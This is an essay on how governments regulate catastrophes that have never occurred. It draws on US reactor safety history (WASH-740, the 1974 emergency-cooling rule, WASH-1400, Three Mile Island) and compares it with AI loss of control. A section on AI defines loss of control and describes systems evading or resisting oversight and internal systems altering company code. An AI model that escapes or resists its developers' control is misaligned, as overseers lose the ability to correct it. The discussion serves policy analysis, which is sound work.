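# Binding rules against catastrophes never observed: reactors, engineered organisms, planetary protection and the comparison with AI loss of control

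## What it means to regulate a disaster nobody has seen

Legislatures and agencies usually write safety rules after an accident, once investigators have established what went wrong. Waiting is too dangerous when the first accident could kill very many people or do irreversible damage. Since the 1960s, governments have several times imposed duties to prevent such disasters before any had occurred. The feared events included a power reactor losing its cooling water, a genetically engineered microbe spreading from a laboratory, and an organism from Mars reaching Earth. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers fear that people could permanently lose control of an advanced system.

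Regulation doesn't always follow the ordinary pattern of responding to a disaster. In *Recalibrating risk*, a study of regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that scholars often assert that crises spur regulation but seldom test the claim. They mention crises that perhaps produced little regulatory change, such as Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and a programme that arose without a crisis, the US Acid Rain Program of 1990. Although Congress was not responding to a single disaster when it created that programme, the harm had been observed, and scientists had spent decades tracing acid pollution and its effects.

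Waiting for harm before regulating can work tolerably well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says environmental regulation is often "stuck in catch-up mode", with controls arriving after a technology is in wide use and has acquired defenders. For example, people put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts such cases as successes if the delay doesn't lead to a sudden collapse or an irreversible loss in nature. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time the harms are plain, too many interests depend on it. If the harm would come as one enormous event, there may be no later chance to apply what was learned from it.

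In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that societies cannot learn from experience with them. Wiener considers uncertainty alone a weaker reason, since ordinary risks are uncertain too. Wiener also explains that legislatures tend to neglect such risks because people judge danger partly by the examples they can recall, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. Experts may therefore worry more than the public does, which reverses the usual picture of an anxious public and calm specialists. Advocates of precaution sometimes omit Wiener's caution that a badly chosen measure can misdirect effort or create a catastrophic risk of its own.

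Legislators who act early may produce useless or harmful policy, while those who delay may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) partly address it by widening what counts as evidence. They observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. That is true, but it is an easy case because physicists understand the mechanism and can calculate its effects. For many feared disasters, experts have much less knowledge on which to base a calculation.

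### How much of the disaster has anyone seen?

A never-observed catastrophe is a disaster of a kind and scale that had not occurred when authorities adopted the rule against it, even if smaller related accidents had. It still fits this definition if it happens later, as one type of nuclear disaster did with the Chernobyl reactor fire and meltdown of 1986, because the later event does not change the evidence the rule-makers had.

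Whether a disaster has been seen is also a matter of degree. Sometimes nobody has seen the whole event, but its parts are familiar. Engineers know from experience that pipes break, pumps fail and metal weakens as it heats, so they can reason about a reactor accident by combining steps they have observed separately. They can't be sure, however, that they have found all the steps and joined them correctly.

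A precursor event is a smaller accident or near miss that shows part of the path to the feared catastrophe. One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It badly damaged a commercial reactor core, but the public received so little radiation that *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports a projected death toll of zero. The accident was strong evidence that a core could melt but much weaker evidence about what a large release would do, and people could also cite it as proof that the safeguards worked.

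In the most extreme cases, nobody has seen any part of the event. No one has found a Martian organism, let alone seen one infect anything. The UCLA article describes another case, the fear that new particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. A few relevant experts thought the possibility deserved formal assessment, while others thought it absurd. Comparison with better-known processes could give only a weak upper limit on the probability. The assessments reassured the experts involved, and the experiments went ahead.

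### Degrees of legal force

A duty is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. Duties to prevent disasters nobody has seen have taken several legal forms, and the form affects who must obey and what those consequences are.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges member states to explore space in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of other worlds and adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Gorove, in *Contamination and the Outer Space Treaty*, identifies these as the first specific international obligations on the subject. The obligations are broad, since states must adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary but are left to decide what is appropriate.

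A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can bind private companies directly. For example, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers a statute gives it, usually in much more technical detail. An example is Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, on the licensing of nuclear facilities. A licence condition binds only one named operator. A reactor's operating licence, for instance, sets limits within which the plant must run, and the regulator can order a shutdown if the operator exceeds them.

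A funding condition binds only those who take public money, and the funder enforces it mainly by withdrawing that money. In the 2010s the US government suspended funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. The suspension did not outlaw the experiments, so a laboratory with private money could have continued them.

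The voluntary standard ranks below all of these and carries no legal consequence of its own. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a detailed policy on preventing contamination between worlds. The 2024 revision describes the policy as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard" (COSPAR, 2024). This wording was meant to stop anyone from describing the policy as mandatory for compliance with Article IX.

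This order of legal force is a poor guide to practical effect. The COSPAR policy ranks lowest but gives spacecraft engineers much more guidance than Article IX, which ranks highest. The policy is also easier to change, and COSPAR (2026) has already replaced the 2024 text with a version that adds a unified policy for icy worlds. Funding conditions can also have more influence than their terms suggest. Few researchers can afford to ignore them where public money pays for most of a field, and according to the UCLA article, public funders' decisions also influence privately funded scientists.

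### What loss of control means

AI loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the effective control of its developers and users, and they cannot readily regain control. Published definitions differ most over how hard recovery must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path" to regaining it. Other definitions are broader. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The playbook also quotes a US Senate bill whose definition, as worded, would include a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

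A definition that wide takes in things that happen every day. To sort the cases, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and ranked them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
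- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

People already encounter deviations in their ordinary use of AI. The comparison with reactors and engineered microbes concerns the two more serious degrees of loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report describes as hypothesised.

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. It also differs from ordinary malfunction, in which a system makes an error, perhaps a serious one, but its operators can still correct it or switch it off. Bommasani and colleagues place loss of control within the broader class of malfunctions, alongside false statements and bias, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. These categories can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape oversight, which would begin as misuse and might end as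 loss of control.

Researchers draw two further distinctions that matter when drafting a duty. The first is between active loss of control, in which a system evades or resists oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions, of such complexity, that they can no longer supervise them in practice. A rule requiring a shutdown mechanism addresses the active kind but does little about the passive kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes control from alignment, which means that a system robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. An aligned system would remain controllable, but developers might also keep a misaligned one under control with sufficient safety measures. A legislature could therefore require such measures before alignment is solved.

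It also matters when the duty begins. Product law commonly applies once a company puts something on the market, but according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future AI systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. That stage may be the riskier one, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards, sometimes in versions designed to comply with any request, and they may be able to alter the company's code or start training new models. Customers, journalists and outside researchers, who might notice trouble in a released product, cannot observe these systems. A system could therefore escape its developer's control before any outsider had used it, when a duty that fell only on those who deploy systems to the public would not yet apply. Whether existing law closes this gap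 is partly unsettled, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question for the EU's AI Act.

### Four regimes and four questions

Four regimes provide the main precedents. Three are American and one is international.

| Feared event | First rule | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor loses its cooling water and the core melts | 1971 (interim criteria) | Federal regulation, enforced through licences | Companies that build or run power reactors |
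| A microbe carrying recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) spreads from a laboratory | 1976 | Condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health | Institutions that take the money |
| An engineered pathogen causes a pandemic | 2014 (funding pause) | Condition of federal funding | Researchers and institutions with federal funds |
| An organism from another world harms life on Earth | 1967 | Treaty | States, which also answer for their private operators |

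Two of the dates in the table involve some judgement, because US authorities had taken earlier steps. They began licensing reactors in the 1950s and requiring review of some risky pathogen research in 2012.

The choice of cases involves judgement too. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) systematically searched the rules of US federal agencies for models that might suit advanced AI. They ranked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission near the top overall. They also tried to measure how far each agency concentrated on improbable, very damaging events by counting related terms in its regulations, but discarded the results as invalid. There is no ready index of rules against unseen disasters from which to draw a fair sample, so famous or long-lived regimes are likely to be over-represented.

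Four questions apply to each regime: what evidence the authorities used in place of an observed disaster, whom the rule bound, what test showed compliance, and how they could tighten or drop the rule.

The evidence for these rules has ranged from physical calculations and probability models, through experiments on the hazard and inference from smaller accidents, to little more than an admission of ignorance. Opponents can check some of these more thoroughly than others. Another engineer can rerun a disputed temperature calculation, but there is no comparable way to check a claim about how Martian microbes would behave.

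Whom a rule binds depends heavily on where the authorities can exert control. Nuclear plants are few, large and run by technically competent organisations, and scientific research depends on grants. The UCLA article argues that in both fields this strong capacity for control made up for weak knowledge of the risk. A regime may therefore owe its success as much to the structure of the industry as to the wording of the duty, so copying the wording for a different industry may not reproduce that success.

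Testing compliance requires an acceptance criterion, a measurable limit that a design or activity must be shown to meet. For a reactor, that might be a maximum fuel temperature. AI developers have no settled equivalent for loss of control. The International AI Safety Report finds that mature safety-critical industries often work to quantified reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

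Such rules are also hard to revise. When a feared disaster doesn't occur, the rule may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been real. The recombinant DNA experiments resumed under tighter laboratory precautions, and no catastrophe followed. The UCLA article accepts that this may show responsible management, but also that the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky. An authority deciding whether to relax such a rule needs evidence beyond the absence of a disaster since the rule was adopted.

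## Calculation from known physics: reactor design-basis accidents

Engineers could study a reactor meltdown in advance more thoroughly than the other feared disasters. They understood the heat source well enough to calculate how quickly an uncooled core would overheat.

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. But many fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and they stay in the fuel and give off heat as they decay. Control rods cannot stop this decay heat, so a reactor needs cooling long after it has shut down.

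The Way–Wigner formula, a standard approximation, gives decay heat as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. Some textbooks use a coefficient of 0.066, which raises every result by about 6%. For a large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year, T is about 31.6 million seconds. One second after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 0.03. P/P₀ is therefore about 0.06, which gives a decay heat of about 180 MW.

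| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 13 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW |

One hour after shutdown, 30 MW of decay heat is enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water per second. The decay heat released during that first hour equals the heat from about 47 seconds at full power. If none of it escaped, it could bring 100 tonnes of uranium dioxide fuel to its melting point of about 2,850°C.

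Damage starts well below that temperature. The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, and the reaction releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle.

### The worst case on paper

In a 1957 report known as WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated what a large release of radioactivity could do to the public. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had requested the report while preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the worst case combined a sudden loss of cooling water with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Brookhaven estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

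Critics of nuclear power cited these figures for years, and many engineers thought them misleading. *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a textbook chapter co-written by the reactor-safety engineer Victor Snell, objects that the analysts assumed about half the reactor's fission products would escape into the open air. It compares the result to a worst-case disaster in a backyard swimming pool, which holds enough water to drown hundreds of people but has no credible way to deliver the right amount to each. The chapter adds that even Chernobyl caused no prompt deaths off the site. This is a reasonable objection to treating the worst case as a forecast, but a count of prompt deaths leaves out cancers that appear years later.

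The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, could not say how likely the worst case was. After polling experts, it suggested odds of around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. A 1964 attempt to update the study produced higher damage estimates because reactors had grown. According to Wellock, one contractor could show only that the odds of a major accident were no higher than one in 500 years of operation, while a second method gave odds so small that the AEC's regulatory staff considered them useless. The AEC did not publish the update.

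Congress passed the liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The act required operators of large reactors to buy that insurance, provided up to another $500 million in federal indemnity, and capped total liability at $560 million. The cap was about a twelfth of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Congress used the calculation to decide who would pay for a catastrophe, and how much, before the AEC had written detailed rules for preventing one.

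### From a credible accident to written criteria

Early reactor licensing relied heavily on judgement. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that reactor designs varied too much and operating experience was too limited for universal standards. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore judged each application separately, asking for "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk to the public. In 1956 the chairman of its expert advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC also had a duty to promote nuclear power, and its commissioners worried openly about stifling the industry with unnecessary rules.

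Reviewers made this judgement more manageable by asking each applicant to analyse the "maximum credible accident", the worst event they thought could realistically happen. In 1962 the AEC built the idea into its siting rule, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant had to postulate an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one, generally a substantial core meltdown, and then calculate the radiation dose to people nearby. A person at the edge of the site could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body in the first two hours. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and US nuclear workers may normally receive 5 rem a year.)

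The applicant had to make pessimistic assumptions throughout: the containment leaks at the highest rate allowed, one of the systems that clean its air fails, the weather is unfavourable, and someone stands in the middle of the plume for two hours without protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, lists these assumptions in its 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC regards 25 rem as a reference value for comparing designs and sites, not as an acceptable dose. It notes that the most exposed person during the Three Mile Island accident received an estimated 0.1 rem. That comparison supports the method only for accidents in which the containment holds.

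The siting rule assumed that the containment would hold, which is the main difference between its accident and the one in WASH-740. In 1966 reviewers examining two large proposed reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, realised that this assumption might be wrong. A molten core of that size might melt through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. Engineers joked that the core would keep going to China, and the problem became known as the "China syndrome". Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that until then experts had believed the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

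Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments, but an AEC task force endorsed the industry's preferred approach of making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. Wellock traces the effect through drafts of the General Design Criteria, the engineering principles that every commercial reactor must meet. The 1965 draft required a containment that would survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" in that case, but much more backup equipment for cooling and electrical power. The AEC issued the final criteria in 1971.

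Regulators are still arguing over how bad an assumed accident should be. Newsroom America published an NRC notice of a workshop on 2 December 2026 about using "maximum credible" and "maximum hypothetical" accidents in analyzing new reactors.

### How a design-basis analysis works

The NRC's glossary defines a design-basis accident as a postulated accident that a plant must be designed and built to withstand without losing the systems needed to protect the public. The standard example is a loss-of-coolant accident in a pressurised-water reactor. A beyond-design-basis accident is one that the designers judged possible but too unlikely to consider fully. The company applying for a licence analyses the design-basis accidents, and the regulator's staff review the analysis.

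The analysis begins with a postulated initiating event. For the largest version of this accident, engineers assume that the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit instantly breaks all the way through and water pours from both ends. They must also analyse a range of smaller breaks. They don't have to explain why the pipe would break, and an applicant can't avoid the analysis by arguing that it never would. The method therefore doesn't require an estimate of how likely the accident is, a question the AEC's experts had been unable to answer.

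Next, the engineers assume that one more piece of safety equipment fails, whichever would do the most harm. For example, an emergency diesel generator might not start, leaving its pumps without power. The remaining equipment must be able to protect the core, so designers install duplicates. This single-failure test is less useful against a fault that disables all the duplicates together. At one West German reactor, a shared manufacturing defect disabled the relays meant to trigger a shutdown.

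A computer model then simulates the accident second by second. The reactor's water is at about 300°C and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. When the pipe breaks, much of the water flashes to steam and escapes in well under a minute. Tanks and pumps inject emergency water, which refills the vessel from the bottom while the uncovered fuel heats up. Where the physics is uncertain, engineers choose assumptions that make the calculated temperature higher. Under the traditional method, they set the reactor's power 2% above its licensed level and its decay heat 20% above the values in a 1971 draft standard.

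Finally, they compare the results with the acceptance criteria. If the highest calculated temperature is below the limit, the design passes that part of the test. The whole demonstration is a calculation, because nobody can test the design by breaking the main pipe of a working power station. Its value therefore depends on how well the model represents a real accident.

### The fight over emergency cooling

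Experiments in Idaho soon raised doubts about the models. Engineers at the AEC's National Reactor Testing Station had built a "semiscale" apparatus with an electrically heated core nine inches long. In late 1970 and early 1971 they let its coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

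The apparatus differed from a commercial reactor in size, design and flow channels, so the tests did not prove that a full-size system would fail. However, the AEC had no large-scale test to counter them, and by then it was relying on emergency cooling to rule out a meltdown as a credible accident. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria, including a limit of 2,300°F (1,260°C) on cladding temperature. Opponents of nuclear power used the doubts about emergency cooling to contest licences for individual plants. To settle the matter for all plants at once, the AEC opened a public rule-making hearing in January 1972.

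The hearing continued into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the technical case on behalf of a coalition of environmental organisations. Its representatives could cross-examine the AEC's witnesses about equations and test results, and some engineers from the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts. Opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it. Press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who favoured strict standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on the cooling systems.

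The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, an official history of reactor safety improvements, leaves open whether the AEC meddled with the research. But it acknowledges that safety studies had to compete for money with more popular reactor development programmes, and that the staff struggled to write well-supported criteria because important experimental results were missing. The AEC could have paid for those experiments years earlier, so its own priorities caused part of the scientific uncertainty.

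The final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, appeared in January 1974. It sets five acceptance criteria for the calculated accident:

- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction with steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
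- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as decay heat requires it.

The temperature and oxidation limits are meant to keep the cladding from becoming so brittle that it shatters when the emergency water reaches it. The temperature limit was 100°F lower than the interim one. The new Appendix K specified many of the pessimistic assumptions the models had to use.

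According to the NRC history, the rule led some reactor designers to make significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant rather than make extensive alterations. The controversy also damaged the AEC. Critics argued that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it, and in 1975 the NRC took over regulation as a separate body with its own protected research office.

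### Testing the calculation

After the hearings the AEC greatly increased its spending on cooling research. The most important experiments took place in Idaho at the Loss of Fluid Test facility (LOFT), which had a small but real nuclear core. Engineers simulated large pipe breaks there in December 1978 and May 1979. Both times the cladding stayed below 1,300°F, about 900°F under the legal limit, and water began to cool it again earlier than expected.

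These results suggested that the required calculations overstated how hot a core would become. LOFT produced only about 50 MW of heat, a sixtieth of the output of a 3,000 MW reactor, so the tests were not a full-scale demonstration. The evidence still helped change the rule. In September 1988 the NRC kept the limits but began to let companies use realistic models instead of the prescribed pessimistic ones, provided that they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits.

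Later research found that the 17% oxidation limit could instead be too lenient, because cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal use and can become brittle before oxidation reaches that level. NRC staff drafted a replacement rule and sent it to the agency's commissioners in March 2016. The commissioners returned it to the staff eight years later, in April 2024, according to the NRC's (2025) response to a petition about the 1974 criteria. The petition had asked the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that may rupture, set at 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones.

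### Does the largest pipe break still belong?

In November 2025 the NRC proposed letting its staff treat pipe breaks at certain locations as beyond-design-basis accidents (*Draft Interim Staff Guidance*, 2025). It reasons that some new designs reduce the danger, for instance by having fewer openings in the reactor vessel or more water above the core, and that engineers can now analyse more reliably how a pipe would fail. The NRC had already accepted such arguments for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a plant must withstand the forces of a pipe rupture.

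Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that the staff would consider whether the design both prevents and mitigates a loss of coolant, and whether its features and the operator's maintenance programmes make failure at that location highly unlikely. The applicant would also have to show, using realistic analysis, that the consequences of a break there would be acceptable. An applicant who succeeded would not need an exemption from the 1974 rule. Exemptions take time, but opponents can challenge them in a licensing hearing, so the guidance might remove an opportunity to contest the decision.

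The physical case for the change is fairly strong. A growing crack in a pipe normally causes a detectable leak before the pipe gives way, which gives operators time to shut the plant down. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented case of a complete pipe break from the causes it examined, and called the existing requirements for large breaks overly conservative. It also acknowledged uncertainty about long-term ageing, forms of damage that might act together, and earthquakes at particular sites.

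The operating record alone can't settle the question. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If no such break occurred in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the average frequency is below about one in 7,000 reactor-years. In a separate effort to relax the rule, proposed in 2005 and again in 2009, NRC staff had to decide which breaks were rare enough for less demanding analysis. They asked experts to estimate the size of break that would occur once in 100,000 years, then adjusted the answer for rare events such as earthquakes. Estimates of such low frequencies depend on the experts' understanding of how pipes fail.

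Some criticism of the draft guidance has come from the industry itself. In *NUGEQ Comments on draft DSS-ISG-XX* (2025), lawyers for the Nuclear Utility Group on Equipment Qualification, which represents about 90% of operating US plants, asked what legal authority the staff had to grant relief from a regulation through non-binding guidance. They wanted minimum criteria instead of examples, and assurance that a pipe judged unlikely to fail would remain so throughout the plant's life. The group did accept that electrical equipment would no longer have to meet the design-basis standard for conditions after an excluded break. Other regulators are more cautious, and Britain's accepts such exclusions only in limited situations.

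The comment period closed in December 2025, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The NRC's wider 2026 rewrite of its licensing rules would also use the estimated frequency of the events that start accidents to decide which accidents belong in the design basis.

### Paths missing from the list

The decay-heat calculation showed that a reactor could melt after shutdown, and WASH-740 gave a rough upper estimate of the damage if the radioactivity escaped. Neither could show that engineers had found every way for such an accident to begin or spread. *Design Basis Accidents* states that no method of identifying possible accidents in advance is guaranteed to find them all. It recommends using several methods together, working backwards from a release of radioactivity and forwards from the failure of each component.

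A known type of accident may still be left out of the design basis. If the thick steel vessel around the core suddenly burst, the rupture could destroy the fuel, the cooling circuit and the containment almost at once, and very few reactors could withstand that. The designers of one modest-sized Russian heating reactor put a second vessel around the first, but this would be prohibitively expensive for a large power reactor. Engineers rely instead on strict manufacturing standards and inspections, and argue that the vessel will fail less than once in a million years. The chapter advises some scepticism about that number, since nobody can derive it directly from experience.

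Designing against a chosen set of accidents can also draw attention away from less dramatic ones. In the 1960s General Electric, which sold reactors and wanted the AEC to rely more on probability, argued that the official list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The Three Mile Island accident began with a routine interruption of the water supply to the steam generators, after which a valve stuck open.

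## Probability models: reactor accidents beyond the design basis

A design-basis analysis assumes one accident and one further equipment failure. A plant that passes can still melt down if several more things go wrong, and its thousands of components could fail in too many combinations for engineers to study one by one. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find the combinations that matter. It estimates how often a system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts along every modelled path to an accident.

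### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree takes one of those failures and traces it back to the component faults that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and either could power the cooling pumps. Each generator fails to start one time in 50: 12 times in 1,000 because of a faulty starter, and 8 times in 1,000 because of a blocked fuel line. Either fault is enough to stop a generator, so the analyst adds their probabilities. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies: 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500. Suppose also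 that one time in ten, nobody restores power before the core overheats. The frequency of this path to a meltdown is then:

1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per year

Multiplying the two generators' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose instead that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables every generator at once, such as a delivery of contaminated fuel. That shared cause alone stops both generators one time in 500. Adding the cases in which they fail separately gives about one in 430, and the path to a meltdown becomes nearly six times as frequent, at about one in 86,000 per year. Buying a third generator hardly helps:

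| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if one failure in ten has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 430 |
| Three | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 500 |

Shared causes were central to the first major dispute over an accident beyond the design basis. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's expert advisory committee, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as an interruption in its water supply. Each plant had about one such disturbance a year. Allowing for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. A country with 1,000 reactors could therefore expect about one such failure a year.

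General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called that estimate "nonsense", according to Wellock, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. An estimate as small as General Electric's is hard to reach without multiplying many failure rates as if the failures were independent.

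### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC was wary of such calculations but came under pressure to attempt one. For its environmental impact statements, it had sorted accidents into nine classes and left out the worst, Class 9, because it judged their probability, about one in 100 million, too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that estimate. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska was also asking for the unpublished update to WASH-740, the AEC's alarming 1957 study of accident consequences.

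In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of the probability and consequences of a major accident. It became known as WASH-1400, or the Reactor Safety Study. Some of the AEC's leaders hoped it would reassure the public. Saul Levine, the AEC official who managed the work, wanted a tool regulators could use. Hanauer had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

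Nearly 60 people worked on the study. They examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For each plant, they drew event trees of the possible accidents, used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail, and then calculated how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm.

In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown of any kind at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final report of October 1975 put it at about one in 20,000. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a meltdown every 200 years on average. The study also concluded that most meltdowns would do far less harm than critics feared,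 because little radioactivity would leave the plant.

The sources of the risk were also unexpected, because small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more than the sudden break of the largest pipe, which had been the focus of the AEC's recent fight over emergency cooling.

### Review and retreat

The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes, hurricanes and other hazards. Statisticians could count plane crashes, but the reactor figures came from a model with large uncertainties. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the summary made the figures seem more certain than they were, and the NRC, by then the regulator, appointed seven experts to review the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group.

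The Lewis group reported in September 1978. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history published by the NRC, the group praised the method and recommended that regulators use it, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainties. It also found that the team had relied on a doubtful weather model, made optimistic assumptions about evacuation, dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and considered only accidents at full power.

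In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It called the original peer review inadequate and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, which was broadly true of the headline numbers, but the NRC still thought the analysis offered important insights.

### Three Mile Island

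Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. The backup supply failed too, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained out through the valve. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that were needed to cool the core, and part of the core melted.

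WASH-1400 had identified small leaks as a likely route to a meltdown. A large break empties the reactor quickly and lowers its pressure, so high-volume, low-pressure pumps can refill it. In a small leak, the pressure stays too high for those pumps to force water in, so the plant depends on smaller high-pressure pumps. The study had also predicted that the containment building would hold the radioactivity in an accident of this severity, and it largely did.

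The study hadn't predicted the sequence of events in the accident. Its model of Surry, which had steam generators of a different design, contained no case in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its probability estimates. American power reactors had then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so at the study's estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there was only about a one in 40 chance of a meltdown by then.

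### The record since 1979

The worldwide record now gives a better test of the WASH-1400 estimate, which would predict about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. Power reactors had run for roughly that long by 2026, and five large ones had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting partial melting at early or experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

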